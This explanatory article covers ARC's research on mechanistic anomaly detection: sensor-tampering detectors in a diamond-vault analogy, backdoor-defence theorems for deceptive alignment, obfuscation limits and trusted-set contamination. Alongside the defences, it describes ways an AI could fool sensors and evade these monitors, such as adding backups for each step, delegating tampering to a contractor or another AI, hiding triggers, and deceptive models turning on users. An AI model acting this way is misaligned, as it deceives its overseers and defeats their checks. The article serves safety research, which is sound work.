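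Matolcsi and his former colleagues agreed that a detector based only on a set of examples would raise some false alarms of this kind, but they disagreed about how often. Matolcsi expected them constantly, even when a robber used a slightly different drill. Others thought that something much more outlandish would have to happen, provided the AI was otherwise benign and left the sensors alone. Matolcsi wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had anything close to an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. ARC aims for methods that work in the worst case, so it needed a way to handle the nanobots regardless of who was right.

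False alarms could be a serious problem because novel actions are often the ones we want from a powerful AI. A commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of a cure for cancer. Nobody can check that a new drug works "for the normal reason" if no earlier drug has worked. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but need not remain healthy for the normal reason. Vaniver had anticipated something like this answer, but wondered whether it would extend to designs for a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy.

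Xu used the same distinction in his interview with Filan. He wanted the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but it could be in the vault for any reason. Filan imagined that the devil appears and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess, which it has never had to think about. Xu agreed that winning at chess was probably a different mechanism from building a wall. But the owner does not care how the AI saved the diamond, as long as the camera shows a diamond because one is there.

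This would leave an AI a lot of freedom. Christiano thought that in many cases it could follow plans that no human could understand, as long as the usual mechanism produced the picture on camera. It is hard to make a detector examine the link between the diamond and the picture without also examining everything that kept the diamond in place.

Xu considered doing this by dividing the system into parts. One part proposes an action, another predicts what the camera will show, and a third decides whether the prediction contains a diamond. If the detector ignored the part that proposes actions, a new style of planning would not set it off. Filan objected that developers would have to find these parts inside a network trained as a whole, or build the network out of separate parts. Xu conceded that he didn't find this version particularly plausible. It also would not fully solve the problem, because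 the part that predicts the camera's view would still have to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar action.

### Two sensors, one diamond

Christiano did not think the problem could be solved with one sensor. A chain of causes leads from the AI's plan through the diamond to the sensor's reading, but the reading doesn't show which link in the chain is the diamond. With two sensors there are two chains, and the point they share is "the diamond is safe". A detector could therefore check whether the sensors agree for the normal reason.

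Xu's example uses a camera and a scale. Suppose a diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor fires half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would fire in 25 per cent of cases (0.5 × 0.5). But both fire in about 50 per cent, because the diamond sets off both. An explanation that left out this common cause would predict only half of the joint firings, so it would fail on the trusted set.

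The sensors can also fire together by accident. Suppose each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of firing when there is no diamond. Both then misfire in one in a million cases without a diamond. We can write the camera reading as A = D + S and the scale reading as B = D + T. If there is a diamond, D is 1 and S and T are 0. If there is no diamond, D is 0, S is 1 if something else makes the camera fire, and T is 1 if something else makes the scale fire.

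Both sensors fire when AB = 1. Multiplying out gives

AB = D² + DT + SD + ST.

The two middle terms are always 0. The first term, D², accounts for all the joint firings caused by a diamond. The last, ST, accounts for about one joint firing in a million on the trusted set. If an explanation has to cover 99.9 per cent of joint firings, it must keep D² but can drop ST, which means assuming that the two sensors never go wrong together.

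Now suppose that a thief takes the diamond and fakes both readings. D is 0, and S and T are both 1, so AB is 1 only because of ST. Yet the explanation could drop ST and still explain the trusted set almost as well.

This exposes the fake, but a detector also has to let new defences through. Christiano's proposal adds a condition for that purpose:

1. The sub-explanation must account for at least 1 − ε of the joint firings on the trusted set, where ε is the small share that might have bad causes.
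2. It must account for each sensor's reading on the new input, taken separately.
3. Among the sub-explanations that meet these conditions, find the one that accounts for the least of the agreement between the sensors on the new input. If it fails to account for the agreement, flag the case.

Suppose the AI builds a wall for the first time and it stops a robber. To explain the camera's reading, the sub-explanation must include the wall, because without it there would be no diamond to see. It must also include the link from the diamond to both sensors, because of the trusted set. Together, the wall and this link imply that both sensors fire, so the case passes even though the action is new.

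If the AI fakes the readings instead, the sub-explanation must include the faults in the camera and the scale, but it can omit the interaction between them. It can then explain each reading without explaining why the two agree, so the test flags the case.

Xu also described how this could change an AI's choice of actions. Suppose an AI can pull any of five levers, at a cost of $1 each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, while the fourth and fifth each make one sensor fire. An AI whose only goal is to make both sensors fire will pull the last two, because that costs $2 instead of $3. If it must also pass the two-sensor test, it has to pull the first three.

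The method depends on a sub-explanation that includes the claims that the camera fires and that the scale fires, but not the conclusion that both fire. Xu acknowledged, "of course that sounds absurd". The step makes sense only if an explanation need not include everything that follows logically from its parts. If "A is 1" and "B is 1" were automatically combined into "AB is 1", every fake would pass. So the proposal needs a definition of explanation that requires some deductions and not others, which ARC does not have.

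Filan next objected that if an AI is very good at getting what it wants, "the AI wanted the sensors to show a diamond" seems to explain both readings with a single cause, much as the diamond does. Xu answered that a mechanism has to be more detailed than this, because wanting a result does not produce it. The AI still has to manipulate the camera and then the scale. But he admitted that "the AI wanted it" sounded like a valid reason too, and called this part of the problem confusing. He thought it would be simpler for a model that only makes predictions than for one that acts.

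*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2023) describes a similar idea using an imaginary helper called Rob, who understands only how a predictor works on the trusted set. Rob follows the calculation behind its prediction for one sensor, then guesses what it will predict for the others. If there is a diamond, he recognises the part of the calculation that detects it and guesses that the other sensors will show one too. If someone has faked the first sensor, he finds the calculation odd and can't tell what the others will show.

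This works only if the model determines once whether the diamond is there and uses the result for every sensor. It might do so on the trusted set but work differently elsewhere. Roger and colleagues are not sure the idea is coherent without further assumptions about how the model represents the diamond.

Another difficulty is that a good AI may improve the sensors, and the test might count this as tampering. Filan imagined two people who watch camera feeds to check that humanity is flourishing. An AI that kept them healthy and helped them concentrate would make their reports more accurate, and might also change how often they agreed.

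Xu was not sure. As a baseline, he suggested that people could make all the improvements themselves while the AI only protected them. If they added a sixth camera to the first five, the AI would ignore it until they had collected a new trusted set in which all six showed the truth. They could use the old cameras to check the new one. This should work if changes are slow, but not if someone replaces every camera at once and nobody can check the new ones.

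In 2022 Christiano thought the two-sensor method looked plausible for simple explanations like those cumulant propagation produces. But the result depends on details of how explanations assign credit, so ARC mostly set the proposal aside until it had settled those details.

### Half-finished tampering

ARC's later proposal also uses several sensors, but relies on what happens when a plan is incomplete. Suppose a thief is on the way to a vault with two cameras, and compare an AI that bars the door and the window with one that fakes both cameras:

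| Actions carried out | Bar the door, bar the window | Fake camera 1, fake camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show the diamond |
| Only the first | Both show an empty pedestal | Only camera 1 shows the diamond |
| Only the second | Both show an empty pedestal | Only camera 2 shows the diamond |
| Neither | Both show an empty pedestal | Both show an empty pedestal |

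If only half of an honest plan is carried out, the diamond may be lost, but both cameras will show the loss, whereas half of a tampering plan makes the cameras show contradictory things. Nobody has to carry out the incomplete plans, because the predictor can forecast what the cameras would show. The test rejects a plan if any subset of its actions leads to a contradictory forecast. The nanobot defence should pass, because if the AI built too few nanobots, both cameras would show the diamond being lost.

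Roger and colleagues published a form of this idea in 2023, drawing heavily on ARC's work. They hoped that any kind of tampering would be reasonably likely to leave evidence if done badly, but warned that some kinds might leave none even when they fail. The predictor also has to represent failed tampering in a way that researchers can use.

Researchers ran experiments based on the same intuition, but without deleting any actions. They trained language models to predict several measurements from a piece of text. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell trusted cases from cases with contradictory measurements. They hoped the probe would classify successful tampering the same way as failed tampering. They used AUROC to score how well the probe separated real successes from faked ones.

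With a model of 350 million parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on a dataset of short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a simulated vault. It did better than the other techniques on stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor, but was far from perfect. It beat simple baselines on an artificial task about edited texts, but did much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. Neither the probe nor any other new technique beat the simplest baselines on a task about whether computer code was correct.

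The last two tasks lack the structure the method needs. Code with an innocent bug may pass some tests and fail others, so contradictory results are not strong evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the failures came from this lack of structure or from weaknesses that would also matter in realistic cases. No AI in these experiments tried to avoid detection.

Matolcsi considers the proposal clever and possibly useful, but he has several doubts. One is that a plan with 50 actions has more than a quadrillion subsets, far too many to check. This does not worry him much, because he expects an efficient search could find the revealing ones.

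A simple calculation supports him in easy cases. If faking each of two cameras takes one action, a random half of the plan will include exactly one of those two actions about half the time. Ten random halves would all fail to do so only about once in 1,000 times. If faking each camera takes ten actions, random halves rarely work, but removing one of those actions would spoil one fake and leave the other intact. Trying this with each action in a 50-action plan takes only 50 tries. An AI could defeat this method by including a backup for every step.

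The problem is harder when the AI gets someone else to tamper, for example by hiring a contractor to fake both cameras. Both cameras show the theft if we delete the hiring from the plan, and both show a diamond if we keep it. No subset of the plan's actions makes the cameras disagree, because the hiring is the only relevant action.

As Matolcsi understands it, ARC's answer is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. A full explanation would include two separate facts, that the contractor will fake camera 1 and that the contractor will fake camera 2. Removing either one would produce the contradiction.

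But we often explain what people do by their goals. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, even if we have no idea where they buy it. Similarly, an explanation might include only that the contractor is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. This would fit both an honest guard and a forger, and it doesn't account for each camera separately. An explanation of the world can't avoid goals altogether, and Matolcsi never learned how much ARC would let it rely on them.

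The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI to do the job. Christiano agreed in 2026 that this is dangerous, and added that the first AI would be unsure whether the second was aligned. ARC hopes to give automated researchers good alignment techniques, just as it would give them to human researchers, but it does not promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning its successors. The detector still has no way to handle tampering that the AI delegates.

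The test can also reject an honest plan when someone other than the AI tampers with the cameras. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and fake the feeds from both cameras, and the AI protects the diamond and the cameras. If we delete the actions that protect the diamond and camera 1, the robber takes the diamond and fakes camera 1's feed but not camera 2's. Camera 1 then shows a diamond and camera 2 shows an empty pedestal, so the test rejects the plan.

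Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution, although he finds the proposal's other problems more worrying. Roger and colleagues had noted the same limitation. They think that tampering by others does not matter in most situations where the aim is to train an AI not to tamper. That may be true of an AI that writes software, but tampering by others does matter for a vault, which exists to keep out thieves. In theory, the two-sensor method might do better here, because the diamond is still the common cause of both readings if the AI protects everything.

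Matolcsi still doubts that the proposal has much to do with heuristic explanations. If an AI wrote its plan in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and see how the forecast changed. Even if the plan were in a code unreadable to humans, researchers could delete random pieces of it. They could also add noise to the AI's activations and look for signs of deception, which people sometimes call "getting the AI drunk". He thinks experiments like these are very promising.

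A good explanation might offer a more principled way to choose what to delete, but as far as he knows nobody at ARC worked out how. The idea always felt to him like an addition, made after ARC realised that its original plan did not work for unfamiliar events. He says he may have misunderstood it, and that a version based on deleting parts of explanations might make sense. He also sees the two-sensor method from 2022 as its forerunner, so the connection may be closer than it seemed to him. But researchers can already try random deletions and noise, while they can't try a version based on explanations until somebody can explain the model.

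## Can two mechanisms always be told apart in reasonable time?

Suppose a model tampers with its sensors through a different mechanism from its usual one, and everyone agrees on what separates the two. A detector still has to distinguish them while the model is running. It could fail because no fast test exists, or because one exists but nobody can find it.

Christiano discusses both possibilities in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a late 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center. His main example is a primality test that a number can pass for two quite different reasons.

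### Primes and impostors

The Fermat test on a whole number n consists of picking a random smaller number a, raising a to the power n and dividing the result by n. The number passes if the remainder is a. With a = 2, the number 7 passes, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. The number 15 fails, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves remainder 8 when divided by 15. Primes pass for every a. The test is fast even for very large numbers, because a computer can reach a huge power in a few steps by squaring repeatedly.

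Most numbers that are not prime fail for most values of a, but a few, known as Carmichael numbers, pass for every value. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

If a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, and so does a raised to any multiple of p − 1. For 3, 11 and 17, the values of p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So when a⁵⁶⁰ is divided by any of these primes that does not divide a, the remainder is 1, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, it also divides a⁵⁶¹, so the remainders still match. Because 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, a⁵⁶¹ and a must also leave the same remainder when divided by 561, which is why 561 passes.

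Primes and the number 561 both pass the test, but for different reasons. A prime n passes because its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 divides n − 1. The number 561 passes because its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, and 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

There are 168 primes below 1,000 and only one Carmichael number, 561, so someone testing random numbers might never find it. But if we search for a three-digit multiple of 3 that passes for every a, we get 561, because no prime fits that description. Christiano worries more generally about searches with an extra condition that is rare among primes and common among other numbers.

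In the analogy, a number that passes the test corresponds to a plan that is predicted to make the sensors show a good outcome. Primes correspond to plans that produce that outcome, and Carmichael numbers to plans that tamper with the sensors. Almost all randomly chosen plans that pass may be genuine, but a planner that searches for passing plans that also meet some demanding condition can still find one that tampers.

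### Finding the better test

The Rabin-Miller test detects that 561 is composite by also checking some smaller powers. If a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1, we halve the exponent and compute the new remainder. This must be a square root of 1, meaning that its square leaves remainder 1. When n is an odd prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and n − 1. If we get 1 and the exponent is still even, we halve it again.

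For n = 561 and a = 2, the powers 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave remainder 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. It is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is not prime. For any composite number, a random a gives this kind of evidence with reasonably high probability.

A fast test therefore exists for primes, but Christiano's concern is a system that has learned the Fermat test and has no way to reach a better one. Rabin-Miller resembles the Fermat test, but there is no obvious automatic way to turn one into the other. Rabin-Miller is also slightly more complicated, so training might find the Fermat test much more easily. Mathematicians were in this position for many years. Christiano calls it "a tall order" for a general method to upgrade the Fermat test, because the method would have to discover, without using any facts about numbers,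 something about primes that by his account nobody knew until the 1970s.

He suggests it might happen if we could describe the better test by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and saying "randomise these", since that description might need fewer parameters than the Fermat test did. Learning the better test might then be no harder than learning the Fermat test. He finds this plausible for a test called randomised AKS, which replaces the number a with a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ once we ignore multiples of n. For example, (1 + X)⁵ has middle coefficients 5, 10, 10 and 5, all multiples of 5, whereas (1 + X)⁴ has 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. Even with a short description, though, one test could be easier to learn by gradient descent than the other.

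An AI system in this position could forecast what the cameras would show after tampering but could not work out whether tampering had occurred, so training it to be honest would not help. Christiano still counts this as a failure of alignment, because people would have built a system that competently disempowers them. He rejects the excuse that the system does not know what it is doing, because he thinks "knowledge" is too vague a concept.

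### One chance in five

In 2022 ARC's "plan A" was to show that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be efficiently distinguished. Christiano guessed there was about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. This was high enough for him to keep working on it.

One reason to think two mechanisms can always be told apart in reasonable time is that it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect what a circuit does without leaving any detectable sign. Christiano also had no counterexample. He was looking for a function that can output 1 through either of two clearly distinct mechanisms, with no known efficient way to tell which one produced a given output. Primality came closest, but good tests are available in that case.

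On the other hand, mathematics has many calculations that depend on a structure without making it explicit. When 15 fails the Fermat test, we learn that it has factors but not what they are. Christiano's other example is a test of whether several workers, who can each do only some of the available jobs, can all be given different ones. We make a grid with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and 0 elsewhere, then calculate its determinant, a single number that depends on all the entries. The determinant is always 0 if no full assignment exists and almost certainly not 0 if one does, so we can learn whether there is an assignment without finding one.

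The claim is also very broad. It covers all circuits, so it would have consequences for number theory and dynamical systems as well as neural networks, and Christiano had seen no claim like it. He gave little weight to the lack of counterexamples, since nobody could say precisely what "distinct mechanisms" meant. Without a definition, other people can hardly search for a counterexample, and ARC might be tempted to change its categories to avoid one.

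### If no fast test exists

If no efficient procedure can recognise tampering, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) alone could not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and most other approaches to alignment would face serious problems too. Researchers have proposed many ways to reward a reporter for answering honestly, but gradient descent could not find an honest reporter, however large the reward. Interpretability would have the same problem, because people might understand a model's calculations in some sense and still have no practical way to tell whether a plan looked good because of tampering.

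In debate, AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and in amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants. Both methods are meant to help people evaluate difficult decisions. But if the best way to plan uses an opaque learned predictor, people still have to find out what the predictor represents. Christiano thinks these methods might fail less severely, by producing systems that are safe but less capable than their rivals. That could still lead to catastrophe if other developers choose the more capable systems.

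He concludes that any approach meant to work for arbitrarily powerful systems would need to use some further fact about tampering. People might still manage without one for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems. He considers three such facts.

The most direct option is to make tampering harder than doing the job. Developers could install many redundant sensors, use AI systems to look for weaknesses in them, and reject any plan whose records contain an oddity that could have been avoided. Christiano worries that if a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, a successful robot rebellion could rewrite the file. He also finds it frightening to depend on a balance of physical power in a world where the most capable systems all, in some sense, want to tamper.

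A weaker requirement is that nobody can fool the sensors by accident. A planner that proposed sensible actions at random would then almost never tamper, so frequent tampering would mean something in the system was aiming at it. Perhaps the part that proposes actions could distinguish deliberate tampering from honest work even if the predictor could not. Christiano considers this the difficult step, because a proposer might also find successful plans without distinguishing the reasons they succeed. But he could not easily turn the primality example into a case of this kind, which suggests the two problems may be different.

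His last and vaguest option is to rely on the AI understanding what it is doing. Primality has little internal structure, while a model that predicts people or diamonds in detail presumably represents how they work. If researchers could define such understanding and show that it rules out cases like the Fermat test, they could check whether a given model has it.

### A game with a hidden trigger

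ARC later found a related problem that it could state exactly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat a deceptively aligned model as a backdoored copy of a cooperative one. The input on which it turns against its users is the trigger. An attacker and a defender play the following game with functions that take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1:

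1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x∗ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f∗ from the same class. It must differ from f on x∗, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f∗ with the trigger, each half the time, and has to determine which.

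The defender has a full description of the function and can obtain as many random examples as time allows, but doesn't see the other function. A class is defendable if a single defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

The attacker's plan has to work for a random trigger because defence would otherwise be impossible. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original. The attacker must also choose the original function f before seeing the trigger x∗. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw x∗ first could choose the function that outputs 1 on x∗ as the original, and one that outputs 1 on some other random string as the backdoored version. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would see a random input and a function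 that outputs 1 on an unrelated random string, and could only guess.

The defender also has the advantage of seeing the trigger, since searching a network for triggers without an example is much harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers triggers that are small fixed patches, which force an image classifier to give a chosen answer whatever the rest of the image shows. It proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has such a trigger is complete for the class of problems called Σ₂ᴾ. A fast method that worked for every network could therefore exist only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* recounts that cryptographers had already shown how to plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect.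 The same researchers could neutralise these backdoors when an input arrived by averaging the model's answers over randomly changed versions of that input, provided the model was smooth enough.

### Unlimited computation

With no limit on computation, the result of the game depends on how varied the class of functions is. The usual measure of this variety is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters.

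Christiano and colleagues prove that when d is large, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is either 1/2 or 1 minus an amount proportional to d × ε, whichever is higher. The defender can therefore approach certainty only if ε becomes much smaller than 1/d.

Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender takes about 200,000 random examples of the given function's behaviour and uses them to predict its output on the given input. The chance that the examples include any input on which f and f∗ differ is at most one in five, so the prediction is usually a good guess at what f would do. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's actual output. With enough votes, the defender provably wins about 98.5 per cent of the time.

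If ε is one in 1,000 instead, the attacker can win half the time. The attacker uses only 1,000 inputs, chosen so that every pattern of outputs on them is possible. It picks a random pattern for f and then changes the output on the trigger alone. The new pattern is just as random as the old one, so it shows no sign of the change.

The theorem at first looks encouraging for deceptive alignment. Suppose developers use roughly as much data as the model has parameters. If a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one on much more than 1/d of the training inputs, training would probably have exposed and removed the difference. We can therefore reasonably expect ε to be small enough for a defence to exist.

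But this defence, which trains new models and compares them with the old one, works because the trigger is random and the new examples will probably miss it. A deceptive model's trigger is not random, since it depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is in training. New models trained in a similar way might also become deceptive for the same reasons, and a majority vote would then favour betrayal. ARC acknowledges that the strategy seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy.

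The researchers also analysed a defender who averages over many functions close to the given one, which works almost as well without learning from examples. They think this approach is more promising, but it still relies on normal functions being good ones. Many people worry that training favours deceptive models because a general strategy of pursuing goals is simpler than a collection of good habits.

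### Defending quickly

A useful defender must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n and of the inverse of the error rate it will accept. In this version of the game, ε must also be below a threshold of the same kind, because otherwise even unlimited computation would not be enough.

Christiano and colleagues show that, under these conditions, any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. A class is learnable, in the standard sense, if a fast algorithm given random examples from any distribution will probably find an approximately correct function. The defender uses the same voting strategy with this algorithm.

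A class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in an idealised setting where every program can consult the same enormous table of random bits. With overwhelming probability over the choice of table, a class of 2ⁿ random functions has this property. Any two of the functions differ on about half of their inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f∗ and the defender wins by default. The researchers also describe a less trivial version, in which each function may have one exception. The attacker can then always insert a backdoor, but the defender only has to read the function's description and check whether the given input is the exception. They conjecture that a similar class exists without the random table if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse.

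Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and each bit's value determines which branch it takes, until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. The theorem covers trees whose number of leaves is polynomial in n, with every input equally likely. The defender needs no examples and only enough time to run the tree once, because counting the bits the tree reads before it reaches a leaf is enough.

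Suppose f and f∗ are trees with at most 1,000 leaves each. A random input reaches a particular leaf k questions down with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the chance that it needs 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or less than one in a million. Suppose also that f and f∗ may differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the trigger takes k questions in f and k∗ in f∗, the two trees also differ on every other input that gives the same answers to those questions. These inputs make up at least 1/2^(k + k∗) of all inputs, so k + k∗ must be at least 60. The trigger was a random input for f, so k is almost certainly below 30, which puts k∗ above 30. A defender who flags any input that needs 30 or more questions will therefore almost always win.

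The researchers call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its output. It is the closest defence in the paper to ARC's original idea, and it should be harder for a deceptive model to escape than a defence based on retraining. If a detector could identify the mechanism a model used to infer that it was no longer in training, a random trigger would not be essential.

Such defences are hard to generalise. For a formula made of "and" and "or" gates, one possible defence is to look for gates that receive an unusual pattern of inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this. It has 31 input bits and agrees with the simple rule "the last two bits are both 1" on every input except one, the trigger. On random inputs, each of its gates receives every possible pattern at least one time in eight, so no single gate does anything unusual on the trigger. The same function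 can be written with a part that checks whether the first 30 bits are all 1, which happens about once in a billion random inputs. In that form the backdoor is obvious, so a defender might have to rewrite the formula before looking for anomalies.

### When the program is obfuscated

Fast defence is impossible for general programs if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a fast procedure that rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, so that no fast observer can tell which of two equivalent programs it started from. Cryptographers have constructed such a procedure from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

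Under these assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable. Boolean circuits are networks of logic gates and are about as expressive as neural networks. No polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if f and f∗ differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, because the trigger is one input in 2ⁿ, a far smaller share than 1/d for such circuits. The finished circuit therefore contains enough information to identify the trigger, but nobody can extract it quickly. Comparing each input with x∗ is a fast test for the trigger, but the defender has no practical way to find this test.

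This seems to answer one version of Christiano's 2022 question. If an exception for one input counts as a distinct mechanism, and the detector has only the finished circuit, then some distinct mechanisms cannot be told apart in reasonable time. This leaves open whether a detector with more information could tell them apart.

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the construction in the proof. But a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, and most already are to the people who try to understand them. No one yet knows whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows with the logarithm of n, are efficiently defendable. They would be a natural place to look for a class that can be defended but not learned.

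### Watching the structure form

The attacker in the proof uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. Developers have something comparable to a key for their own models, because they can observe the whole training process, including the data. ARC hopes that developers could use this information to detect what they can't find from the finished weights alone.

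In his post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer writes that analysing a network's weights would be hopeless in the worst case if somebody had obfuscated them. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it to the network. He says ARC believes this is necessary for any probe that has to withstand an adversary. In his 2026 comments under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano likewise expects ARC to learn its explanation of a model during training.

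It is less clear what the record should contain. Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games without human training data. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with the random numbers it used, determines the whole network. But a detector could not rerun all of AlphaZero's training for every check. Winer suggests that a useful record might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He admits that many of these ideas are half-baked and that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example. He says it will be "a huge red flag" if ARC keeps failing on simple ones.

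The approach also depends on seeing how the model was trained, which a company that downloads a finished model usually cannot do, and a record of training would not cover later changes to the weights. ARC has proposed studying a version of the backdoor game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, but the 2024 paper has no theorem about it.

Some evidence suggests that triggers learned from data are harder to hide than triggers built with cryptography. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a trigger only through the labels on training examples. Any procedure that installs the trigger must learn its rule from those examples, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. If the rule can be learned, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can recover it by running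 the same procedure.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret was designed to make the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The result doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, in which the attacker chooses the function directly. But it offers little help with deceptive alignment, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and MAD is meant to work without them.

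### A slow model and a fast one

In safe distillation, ARC's easier version of the problem, the detector has to flag when a fast, untrusted model U gives a different answer than a slow, trusted model T would. It has to do so in about the time U takes to run.

Suppose T takes an hour for each answer and U takes a second. Running T on every answer would catch every betrayal, but it would take 3,600 times as long as running U alone. Running T on a random 1 per cent of answers would be fast enough for some purposes, but it would miss any given betrayal 99 per cent of the time.

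A faster method is possible in principle. U has learned to solve the same problems as T, so the information needed to predict T's answer may be in U's calculations, even when U gives a different answer. ARC's rough idea was to find parts of the two models that play equivalent roles, then use the relevant parts of U to predict T. ARC thought it would need to solve safe distillation before general MAD.

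Matolcsi objects that there may be no equivalent parts to find. In his example, U is a strong chess program and T is exhaustive search, which considers every possible continuation of the game. With about 30 moves available in each position, looking ten moves ahead means examining about 590 trillion sequences, and a full search would take far longer. U must therefore use a quite different method, yet the two often choose the same move. Matolcsi can't imagine matching U's activations with parts of the search, or using such a match to notice when U plays badly on purpose.

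He is almost as pessimistic about realistic cases. U might answer in a single pass through its network while T writes out a long chain of reasoning. If the models can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about what is on the web and what people tend to say. He also doesn't see how having T would help anyone build the detector.

A fast detector might still be possible in the chess example, since there might be a way to predict T's move without matching the two programs part by part. Christiano has since suggested estimating how likely U is to win a particular game instead. An estimator that captured how U plays should give a lower probability when U is not playing to win, without needing to refer to exhaustive search. ARC does not yet have such an estimator, and Christiano expects explaining a chess program to be about as hard as explaining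 a language model.

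## Where would a trustworthy record of normal behaviour come from?

Even a fast and precise detector can fail if its record of normal behaviour is wrong. Every version of MAD compares a new case with a trusted set, and the theory assumes that the model behaved well on that set. In practice, people would have to build the set from a model's past behaviour, and the models of 2026 do not always behave well.

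"Behaved well" can also mean either that the results were good or that the mechanisms that produced them were good. People can often check the results, but the detector depends on the mechanisms, which nobody can yet inspect directly.

### When the bad share exceeds ε

Xu's whitelist treats a mechanism as normal if it appears even once in the trusted set, so it can't tolerate any errors in that set. ARC's later test can tolerate some, because it can leave out any part of the explanation that accounts for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases.

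In the vault example, ε was 0.001, so a sub-explanation could leave up to ten of the 10,000 cases unexplained, and only five cases involved a false camera picture. Suppose the owner had misjudged her records and 20 of the pictures were false. A sub-explanation that left them out would cover only 99.8 per cent of the cases, less than the required 99.9. Every acceptable sub-explanation would therefore include false pictures as one of the reasons a diamond appears on camera, and the detector would stay silent the next time a thief fooled the camera. It would still raise an alarm when a clamp saved the diamond in an earthquake, because a sub-explanation could leave out the three earthquakes.

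The test fails abruptly, catching the next false picture when the set already contains ten but missing it when the set contains eleven. The owner gets no warning, because a detector that has learned to classify tampering as normal raises fewer alarms.

Contamination does less damage when it is divided among several kinds of misconduct than when it is all of one kind. Suppose the set contains eight cases each of three tricks. The test can still catch each trick, because it only has to leave out the one used in the new case, which leaves eight cases unexplained. It fails if the new case uses two tricks and either would have been enough alone, as when a thief replays old video and also hangs a photograph in front of the lens. Leaving out both would leave 16 cases unexplained, which is too many. The worst contamination comes from a general habit, such as doing whatever will score well, because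 all the cases it produces count towards the same mechanism.

### Variety against checking

The trusted set has to be checked thoroughly. It also has to be varied, because the detector treats any behaviour missing from it as abnormal.

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case and works 2,000 hours a year can check 24,000 cases a year. If the model has 10,000 features that might appear for the first time, the bound for Xu's whitelist after one year of checking allows a false alarm on up to 42 per cent of new inputs. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about ten million cases, or more than 400 years of one reviewer's work.

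Auditing a random sample takes much less work. If 24,000 cases drawn at random from the ten million contain no misconduct, we can be 95 per cent confident that the share of misconduct in the whole set is below 3/24,000, or one in 8,000. The owner can then set ε to one in 8,000.

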